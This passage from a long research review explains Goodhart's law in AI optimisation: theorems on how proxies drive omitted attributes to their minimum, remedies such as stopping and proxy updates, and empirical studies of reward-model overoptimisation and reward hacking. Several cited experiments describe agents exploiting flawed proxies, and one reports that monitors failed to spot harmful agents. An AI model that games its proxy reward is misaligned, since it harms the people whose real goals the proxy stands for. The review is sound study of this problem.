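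If these reward models had light-tailed errors that were independent of true utility, optimising them should not cause overoptimisation. But other researchers had already measured overoptimisation in small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent.

### When selection does active harm

An independent error can waste effort, but it cannot make the selected options worse on average than a random choice, because higher true utility never makes an option less likely to pass the threshold. "Catastrophic" in the title of the 2024 paper therefore means losing the entire benefit of optimisation. For a chatbot, that means returning to about the quality it had before this stage of training. The result would be much worse for a system whose unselected actions were dangerous.

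Two other papers use different names for the same outcomes, so their results are easy to misread. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) looked mainly at whether the proxy still correlates with the goal among the highest-scoring options. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) also looked at the value the goal itself reaches.

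| True utility and error | Average true utility under ever harder selection | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, both normal | Keeps rising, although the proxy becomes less informative among the survivors | "Benign" (Majka and El-Mhamdi); "weak" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) |
| Independent, error much heavier-tailed | Rises, then returns to the unselected average | "Weak" (Majka and El-Mhamdi); "strong" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang); "catastrophic" (Kwa and colleagues) |
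| Dependent, with the largest errors on the worst outcomes | Falls to its minimum, or without limit | "Strong" (Majka and El-Mhamdi); "infinite" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) |

Even in the milder heavy-tailed case, the problem can begin under weak selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a goal with upper and lower limits and an error with a power-law distribution, a common kind of heavy tail. They suggest that if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires 0.99995. If the error is instead normally distributed, their rough formula suggests that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays useful until selection is stricter than about one in 50 billion. A high correlation in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence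 of safety unless people also know something about the tails.

Selection does active harm only if the error depends on true utility, but the error need not be biased or heavy-tailed. Suppose 99 per cent of options are as in the normal example and 1 per cent are scams worth −10. The proxy is right about the scams on average, but scams are hard to assess, so its errors for them have a standard deviation of 20.

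| Threshold for the proxy score | Scams among the options that pass | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1% | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 51% | −4.0 |
| 6 | 99.5% | −9.9 |

Mild selection removes some of the scams, but strong selection leaves almost only scams. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the expected value of the goal can fall towards minus infinity as selection gets stricter. In their construction, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse.

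El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system that shows a user a series of items and adjusts them to the user's replies. The proxy underestimated how much past items would shift the user's tastes, and its correlation with the goal was 0.8. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the best scored 56,539 on the goal. The one with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. They describe this result as suggestive rather than compelling, since they designed the toy model themselves. It does show how one wrong assumption about users can produce a dependent error.

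Majka and El-Mhamdi found that some kinds of dependence between the goal and the error do little harm. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as selection strengthens, whether the correlation is positive or negative. They also studied a case in which low values of the goal tend to come with large errors. In that case, selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, although heavier tails are usually worse.

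When a proxy's error depends on true utility, selection can also lose most of its benefit without doing harm. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except for options worth between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error. The highest scores then almost always come from options in that range, so average true utility levels off as selection gets stricter instead of growing without limit. The paper gives the final level as 0, but it should be 1, because better options within the range need a smaller error to reach a high score.

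In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that active harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. A proxy for human preferences leaves many things out, so its error can grow in many directions, and nobody can measure the tail of that error without already knowing the goal. They conclude that developers cannot find the point at which optimisation becomes harmful in advance and should set a firm limit on optimisation.

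Uncertainty about the tail of the error distribution is a valid concern, but it does not establish that harm is the default. The theorems cover particular distributions, and a heavy tail alone only brings true utility back to average. To conclude that harm is the default, we also need a reason to expect the largest errors to fall on bad outcomes. Competition for resources is one such reason, because a plan that neglects something people value can use more resources to raise its score.

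### Correcting for known error

If people know how large the errors in their estimates tend to be, they can correct for them before choosing. Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian methods for this, which they called "disciplined skepticism". When everything is normal, the correction moves each estimate towards the average of all options, keeping this fraction of its distance from that average:

variance of true utility / (variance of true utility + variance of error).

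The fraction is one half when the variances are equal, as in Neyman's example. Correcting every estimate by the same fraction removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose true utility has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A speculative project's estimate of 4, with an error variance of 3, falls to 1 after correction. A well-studied project's estimate of 2, with an error variance of one third, falls to 1.5, so the well-studied project is the better choice.

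The effect on the choice is larger when the error is heavy-tailed. In the earlier example with Student's t-distribution, an option that scores exactly 3 has an expected true utility of 1.0, while one that scores exactly 10 has only 0.41. An agent that knew this would pick the option that scores 3. It could search without limit and not overoptimise, because it would treat an extremely high score as a sign of error.

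The distributions needed for a correction are hard to know. Hierarchical models can estimate some of the missing information by analysing many similar options together. Smith and Winkler's paper took this approach, as did a similar paper published a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of the later paper. But *Expected value estimates you can take somewhat literally* points out that the correlation between estimates and true values is hard to determine, especially for speculative projects, and that corrections are very sensitive to this correlation when the tails are heavy.

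In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Stuart Armstrong asks what an agent could do if it knew only that Goodhart's law applied to its proxy. He begins with an agent that knows its proxy may be wrong but thinks errors in opposite directions are equally likely. The possible errors cancel out, so the agent maximises the proxy as if it were exact.

People usually expect that maximising a flawed proxy would be worse than carrying on as usual, for example when a nail factory's proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. Armstrong turns this expectation into a constraint on the agent. The agent rules out every possible true utility under which maximising the proxy would beat the default policy of carrying on as usual, then maximises the average of those that remain. This average generally differs from the proxy, so the agent no longer simply maximises the proxy. The constraint also gets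 tighter as the agent becomes more powerful, because the proxy's error must be large enough to cancel a larger gain on the proxy.

A commenter objected that the agent might find another bad plan. Suppose the plan that maximises the proxy scores 100 and a slightly different one scores 99. If the agent learns that the first is worse than the default, it can't infer anything about the second unless it also assumes that similar plans have similar errors. Armstrong replied that "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information", and planned to add other things that people know about their goals.

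Another commenter gave an example in which true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is x. Both x and y draw on a shared pool of resources that limits their sum to 20. They start at 2 and 10, so true utility is 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the spare resources and lifts true utility to 30. After that, each further unit of x reduces y by one, and true utility falls to 20 by the time y reaches zero. Even an agent that knew its proxy would eventually fail would need to know the size of the pool to stop in time.

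## What happens to the things an objective leaves out (2020 to 2026)

A proxy is likely to be most wrong about bad outcomes when neglecting one valuable thing frees resources for another. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed such competition for resources in a general model. Their model covers subset proxies, and Cross and colleagues later adapted it to tradeoff proxies.

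### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. True utility U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A cost function C represents limited resources. Raising any attribute raises C, and a state is feasible only if C is zero or less. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

The designers give an AI a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. Starting from the present state, the AI changes the world gradually through feasible states until the proxy score reaches its highest feasible value. If there is none, the score rises without limit. The results hold for any such route, so they do not depend on the AI's algorithm.

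Theorem 1 is that if the AI settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. If an unmentioned attribute, such as beauty, were still above its lower bound, the AI could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy score. It could then raise the score by spending those resources on an attribute that the proxy does mention, so it would not have settled on that state. Stuart Russell had observed that neglected variables often go to extreme values, and in this model they always do.

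Neth points out that the proof still applies when nobody values the attributes in the proxy for their own sake. Suppose a school cares about learning but maximises test scores, and the two compete for teachers' time. Learning ends at its minimum, even if it had risen with test scores for years.

### When an omitted attribute survives

Theorem 1 requires every attribute to compete with every other. One reviewer thought this kind of assumption was "doing a lot of work" and that the paper did not explain it well enough, according to NeurIPS's review page, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

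The assumption fails when an unmentioned attribute helps to produce a mentioned one. For example, suppose a company divides 10 units of money between machines and staff health, and its output equals the two amounts multiplied together, because sick staff cannot run the machines. To maximise output, it spends 5 on each and produces 25. If true utility is output plus four times health spending, this split gives a true utility of 45, while the best split, 7 on health and 3 on machines, gives 49. Maximising output therefore gives health less than the ideal amount, but far more than the minimum.

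An attribute can also survive if the AI partly shares people's goals. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. In the AI version, a number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' real objective, drives the AI's behaviour. An attribute that nobody evaluates keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its proper weight.

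Suppose an AI divides 100 units of effort between two equally important aspects of quality, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 50 each. If the evaluation covers only one aspect and gives it its proper weight, the other gets 20 units at λ = 0.5 and about 1 unit at λ = 0.9. The unevaluated aspect always gets some effort in this example because the first bit of effort brings a very large return. Wang and Huang note that without such returns, the AI may abandon an unevaluated aspect entirely.

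They also argue that giving an AI more tools makes evaluation less complete, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. These are counts of possible omissions, many of which may hardly matter.

### A recommendation system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, which gives a true utility of 20.

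Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers maximise only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible route, on which revenue and engagement quality stay equal to each other, as do diversity and well-being. The starting levels are invented, but diversity and well-being start high, as assumed in the paper.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
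|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare attention, so no attribute has to fall. It then takes attention from diversity and well-being, which still raises true utility until all four attributes are equal. That is the best possible state, but the system continues past it because the proxy score is still rising. Gaining the last 1 per cent of the proxy score lowers true utility by almost 2 points.

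A more complete proxy would lead to higher true utility, which ends at about 17.3 when the proxy includes three attributes and at 10 when it includes only one.

### When the losses have no limit

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the final state can be arbitrarily bad, whereas Theorem 1 does not establish that it is bad at all. If the condition holds, there is a threshold for every combination of true utility level u, subset proxy and unmentioned attribute. True utility ends at or below u whenever the attribute's lower bound is below that threshold. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

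The condition is that, for every u, the set of states with C ≤ 0 and U ≥ u, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact. Here that means the set includes its own boundary and no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity within it. So nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually running out of resources or pushing true utility below u.

The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. A state is acceptable if its true utility is at least u. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. If the lower bound allows it, the AI can lower an unmentioned attribute slightly from that state and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. The new state scores higher on the proxy than every acceptable state. So the states with the highest proxy scores are all unacceptable, and the AI eventually leaves the acceptable set.

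The thresholds are easy to work out in Neth's earlier example. True utility is happiness x plus beauty y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the AI maximises happiness alone.

| To guarantee that true utility ends below | The lower bound on beauty must be below |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.26 |
| 0 | −4.32 |

Each threshold is the least beauty a state can have with that much true utility. For example, a state with 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty uses all the resources and has a true utility of 6. With any less beauty, the resources don't allow enough happiness to reach 6.

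Neth also gives a case in which compactness fails. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the AI maximises y. Each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the AI does exactly what people would want. Lowering the bound on x from 0 to −10 raises final true utility from 10 to 20. But an AI that maximised x here would be harmful, and with a lower bound of −10 on y, true utility would end at −5.

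Diminishing returns and rising resource requirements both make compactness more likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine them in a quantity they call sensitivity, which is roughly how much true utility an attribute adds per unit of resources spent on it. Compactness holds if the sensitivity of every attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and the resources needed to raise an attribute never become negligible.

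The paper presents the recommendation system as an example of Theorem 2, but it does not quite fit. Squaring makes a diversity of −3 use as much attention as a diversity of 3, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. True utility ends at 14.1 however low the bounds are. The example does illustrate Theorem 1 if the lower bounds are zero, but the losses are limited.

### Neth's objections to compactness

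Neth's first objection is that compactness does not establish that optimising a proxy makes things worse than they were, because that depends on the lower bounds and the starting point. In an example where compactness holds and neither happiness nor beauty can fall below zero, maximising happiness leaves a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each and a gain if it started with 2 of each.

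If beauty can fall to −4, true utility ends at about 0.3, a large loss from either starting point. Real attributes differ in how far they can fall. A person's well-being may fall far below neutral, as in this case, while a website's content can't become less diverse than a single kind of item.

His second objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than 0, the set for u = 0 contains every state, including those in which some attribute has fallen towards minus infinity, so the set is unbounded. Yet a lower limit on utility need not change which states people prefer. Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states and the AI's behaviour stay the same, but compactness no longer holds.

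This is a serious objection to using compactness as a general test for proxy failure. It weakens the reasoning behind Theorem 2 less, because the proof for a given level u uses compactness only at that level. On Neth's S-shaped scale, a true utility of 0.5 corresponds to x + y = 0, and the set of feasible states with true utility of at least 0.5 is compact. So if the lower bound on beauty is below −4.32, true utility is still guaranteed to end below 0.5. A lower bound on utility rules out unlimited losses, but not large ones.

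### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions, each of which implies something about true utility when combined with Theorem 1. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, all the unmentioned attributes end up at their lower bounds, so the AI's final state cannot have the highest true utility.

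Minimal Balance is plausible whenever the proxy omits an attribute that is worth some sacrifice of the others. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would give something to at least one of the people absent from the talks. The condition can fail if increasing the omitted attribute requires too large a sacrifice. Suppose the limit is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, and neither attribute can be negative. The best state has x = 0, because any increase in x would reduce y by too much, so an AI that maximised y alone would find that state.

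But an AI that misses the best state might still have improved the world enormously, so the Actual Balance condition is defined relative to the starting state. It holds if some attribute the proxy leaves out is now above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that the AI's final state is worse than the state it started from. In the example with happiness and beauty, both bounded at zero, Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 of each and fails if it starts with 2 of each.

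These conditions also require less precision about true utility. Compactness is defined by levels of utility, whereas Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best.

Given Theorem 1, the conclusion follows from Actual Balance in one step, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether Actual Balance is true of the real world. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is already "somewhat well-rounded" and that people who cannot measure everything that matters should be wary of changing it radically.

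Earlier work gives some support to this. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) studies robots that learn what people want from the way they have left their surroundings. Such a robot, entering a room full of unbroken vases, can infer that the person living there has taken care not to break them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add that human activity continues to push the world towards states people like, and that evolution has fitted people to conditions they did not create, such as the amount of oxygen in the air.

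Actual Balance is harder to satisfy if the AI greatly increases what is possible. The limit of 20 in Neth's example represents present resources. If technology raised it above 65, a world with no beauty could have more than 6 units of happiness, making it better than the starting state of 3 and 3. Actual Balance would then fail, though Minimal Balance would still hold. If true utility were happiness multiplied by beauty, a world without beauty would be worth nothing however large the resources, so Actual Balance would still hold. Actual Balance is therefore most secure for attributes that are essential in the sense used in the fragility argument.

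Optimisation can also do harm when Actual Balance fails. In the recommendation system, a starting state with 2.5 each of revenue and quality and 5.5 each of diversity and well-being has a true utility of 16. Actual Balance fails for this state because the best state without diversity has a higher true utility, 17.3. Maximising revenue and quality still lowers true utility to 14.1, because it removes well-being as well as diversity.

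None of these conditions is enough to predict when the decline begins. Theorem 1 is about the state in which the AI finally settles, and Neth acknowledges that a proxy may improve things in the short run. Predicting the timing would require stronger assumptions about how the AI reaches its final state.

### Measuring the loss

Neth defines two measures of how much a proxy costs:

ideal proxy loss = highest feasible true utility − true utility at the proxy's maximum

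actual proxy loss = true utility at the start − true utility at the proxy's maximum.

With happiness and beauty bounded at zero, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 if the world starts with 3 of each. If it starts with 2 of each, the actual loss is −0.25, which is a gain.

The ideal loss is the most utility that anyone should give up to replace the proxy with true utility. If discovering and maximising true utility uses up 1 unit, the net result is 5.64, which is better than using the proxy. But if the world started with 3 of each, that result is worse than doing nothing. The choice therefore depends on whether people have to optimise something or could leave things as they are.

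An actual loss may still be small. Marklund and colleagues point out that a robot that knocks over a vase has made things worse without causing a catastrophe. They first compare an AI's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. This differs from Neth's comparison with the starting state, because an AI that slows a decline that was already coming can be better than no AI even though the world ends up worse than it started. To judge how bad a loss is, they use a second benchmark, the value of a very simple course of events unconnected to human preferences. The closer an AI's performance comes to that value, the more it has undone of what made the world good for people.

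### Holding the omitted attributes constant

The simplest remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is an AI that keeps every unmentioned attribute at its present level. If the proxy also values the mentioned attributes correctly given those levels, any gain in the proxy score is an equal gain in true utility. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 3, an AI that keeps beauty at 3 can raise happiness to 3.58. True utility then rises from 6 to 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64.

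People would not need to measure the attributes the proxy leaves out, but the AI would have to detect and control things that its designers may be unable to list. A NeurIPS reviewer also doubted that these attributes should be kept constant. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the AI has to keep cutting it back.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) had already found this kind of interference in agents penalized for departing from the starting state. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes the incentive to interfere, since the tree would have grown anyway. But an agent rewarded for saving a vase may then break it to avoid the penalty, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A third method compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent gains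 nothing by undoing its earlier work.

### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let people review the AI at regular intervals and give it a new proxy or switch it off. Regular reviews are not enough on their own, because between two reviews an AI could make an enormous cut in an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy score. If people must prepare for the worst possible AI, they can do no better than to switch it off immediately.

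The paper therefore assumes an efficient AI, which does not waste resources or change attributes more than its gains require. Designers can then choose a proxy that covers the J most sensitive attributes, which are those that currently add the most to true utility per unit of resources. Small improvements in this proxy also improve true utility, because the AI moves resources from less sensitive attributes to more sensitive ones.

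In the recommendation system, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At the start, revenue and quality have a sensitivity of 1/6, while diversity and well-being have 1/12, which makes revenue and quality the right proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the system should stop. If it continues, diversity and well-being become more sensitive than revenue and quality, and optimising the old proxy moves resources in the wrong direction.

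Reviews must be more frequent when the AI changes the system faster. If revenue and quality each rise by 0.1 a day, the system will be almost exactly at its peak at the third weekly review. If they rise by 1 a day, the system reaches its worst state before the first review. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even if people can reverse every change. The guarantee holds only near the state for which the designers chose the proxy.

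Combining updates with constancy gives the strongest result. At each review, designers put the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the AI holds all the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this process converges to the best feasible state, assuming compactness and suitably smooth, curved utility and cost functions. For example, suppose revenue is 1, quality and diversity are both 5, and well-being is 7, for a true utility of 18. If the proxy covers revenue and well-being, the AI moves both to 5, and true utility reaches its maximum of 20 after a single update.

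This requires information close to what designers lacked in the first place. They must be able to measure any attribute that might enter the proxy, and know how much each one adds to true utility and how many resources it uses. Neth and the NeurIPS reviewer both object that people who knew all this would hardly need a proxy. The reviewer adds that people often don't know what they are most sensitive to.

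The objection is a little too strong, because choosing which attributes to include requires only a comparison at the present state. Users of a website may know that they want more variety without being able to rank every possible website. That could guide the next small change, but the designers would still have to notice attributes nobody has complained about yet.

### Stopping when things get worse

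Neth's "chill optimization" stops the AI once true utility starts to fall. It requires less of people, who do not have to measure individual attributes or sensitivities. Researchers have studied a related method, early stopping, in trained AI systems.

The recommendation system shows why a rough judgement might be enough. True utility is almost flat near its peak, so people would struggle to spot the exact moment to stop, but they would lose little by stopping slightly late. If they couldn't notice a fall of less than a whole point, they would stop when true utility was 19, which is still better than the 18 they started with. But by then true utility is falling much faster. If revenue and quality were each rising by 1 a day, waiting one more day would reduce it to 14.1.

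The method does not guarantee any improvement, because a badly chosen proxy may lower true utility from the start. Stopping then only limits the damage. Neth also points out that people need to know why things are getting worse. They may switch off a useful AI if a natural disaster lowers true utility while it is helping, or leave a harmful one running if other improvements hide the damage it is doing. Even when people identify the cause correctly, laws or institutions may keep a failing policy in place.

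If designers limited an AI's capabilities in advance, they would not need to react in time. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, using a different model, that with the right limit an AI optimising a fixed proxy can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results. For the recommendation system, the right limit would stop revenue and quality from rising above 5. Designers would have to know that figure before they had seen true utility fall.

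## What happened when learned objectives were optimised hard (2022 to 2026)

Designers need to know how true utility changes as optimisation gets stronger so that they can stop an optimiser in time or limit its abilities in advance. From 2022 onwards, researchers measured this in trained AI systems. Nobody can measure true utility directly, so they used a second score as a stand-in and kept it out of training. Most papers call this stand-in the true reward or the gold reward.

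### Larger networks and sudden falls

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: steering self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions for a city, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earned reward. The researchers then made the agents more capable, mainly by giving them neural networks with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters.

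For five of the nine proxies, larger networks ended with a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, for example, the true reward depended mainly on commuting times, and the proxy was average speed. Small networks let the self-driving cars merge onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp, a change that tests on the smaller networks would not have revealed. The highway had more cars than the ramp, and they could now keep their speed, so average speed rose while the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck.

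The kind of error mattered. Four proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to a fall as the networks grew, though a second did when the researchers trained the agent for longer. The other five left something out, measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the road network, and four of them led to a fall.

The insulin result is weaker evidence than the traffic one because it depends on which objective is treated as the true reward. In 2022, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, so the true reward fell even though the patient was healthier. A later paper on the same task made health the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy, and either choice is defensible.

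Pan and colleagues also tested whether monitors could spot harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Every monitor did worse than chance, or only slightly better, on at least one of the five tests.

### The shape of the curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of the experiment. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of this "gold" model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

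The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described its path using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. A larger a means a faster early gain, and a larger b means an earlier and steeper decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

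The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is where log d = a/b − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL divergence at which all the gain has gone | 4 times that of the peak | about 7.4 times that of the peak |

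If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. The score falls back to its starting value at a divergence of 25, which takes about 200 billion samples. The number of samples needed therefore keeps best-of-n from going far past its peak. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

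Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result for the KL penalty might depend on their training settings.

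The size of the language model made less difference than one might expect from Pan's results. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that a more capable system always exploits a given proxy sooner.

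An independent, normally distributed error can slow the rise of true utility but never reverse it, so something else must have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal failures, in which the proxy scores answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons should delay these failures. Under some simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, so ten rounds would add about 2.3 × b × d.

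### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model lets researchers score millions of answers and plot a complete curve. But the curve only shows how far a small proxy model departs from the larger gold model that taught it, not how far the gold model departs from people. All the models in Gao's experiment came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share the same errors, and an answer that both the proxy and the gold model scored too highly would look like an improvement. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a large reward model in the same role in *Correlated Proxies*. They did not train a chatbot on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

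Other researchers have found similar curves with different stand-ins. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

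*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task for which an exact check exists. The researchers trained a model for 150 steps against weakened versions of the check and scored every attempt with the exact one. Under one weakened check, the proxy score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Three of the four kinds of weakness caused problems, and the fourth was harmless. In one case, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps because the check only passed or failed its decision. Once the decisions were right, the check could no longer distinguish between attempts, even if the reasons for the decisions were still wrong.

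### How much more data would help

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They assumed that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proved that the average gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

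Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is small, it sets the limit, and more optimisation can help. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind raises the limit very slowly. Doubling the limit means raising the number of comparisons, M, to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best gold score grew about as predicted. For the smallest proxy, growth with the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, but growth with log M explained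 almost as much, 99.0 per cent. Growth in direct proportion to M explained only 57.1 per cent.

### Ensembles of reward models

One approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose five models score a bad answer 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and all give a decent answer 3. The bad answer has the higher average, 3.4 to 3, but it loses if developers use the lowest score or subtract a large enough penalty for disagreement.

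In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules in a copy of Gao's experiment. They flipped a quarter of the gold model's choices to imitate disagreement among human judges. With five proxies and either cautious rule, best-of-n showed no overoptimisation at up to 12,500 samples. Under the flipped labels, the final gold score was up to about 75 per cent higher than with a single proxy. Averaging the proxies' scores did not stop the gold score from declining. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which also limited the gains.

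Results on human preference data were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and size, using five pretraining runs. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar answers. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

On a summarising task, ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs selected summaries that beat the original model's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles from a single pretraining run and 85.3 per cent for single reward models. A larger reward model judged which summary was better.

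Even in the varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. About 8 per cent of the answers in one set of training data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward models in each ensemble gave all these answers similar scores, so a penalty for disagreement had no effect.

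*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this difference mathematically. As an ensemble grows, optimising it comes closer to optimising the average score its models give. Independent errors cancel out in that average, but a bias the models share remains however many models developers add.

### Why the true reward turns, and when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for a stopping rule that needs no measurements of true reward. They first trained agents in thousands of small artificial problems, such as mazes and randomly generated decision trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a real designer's proxy would fail.

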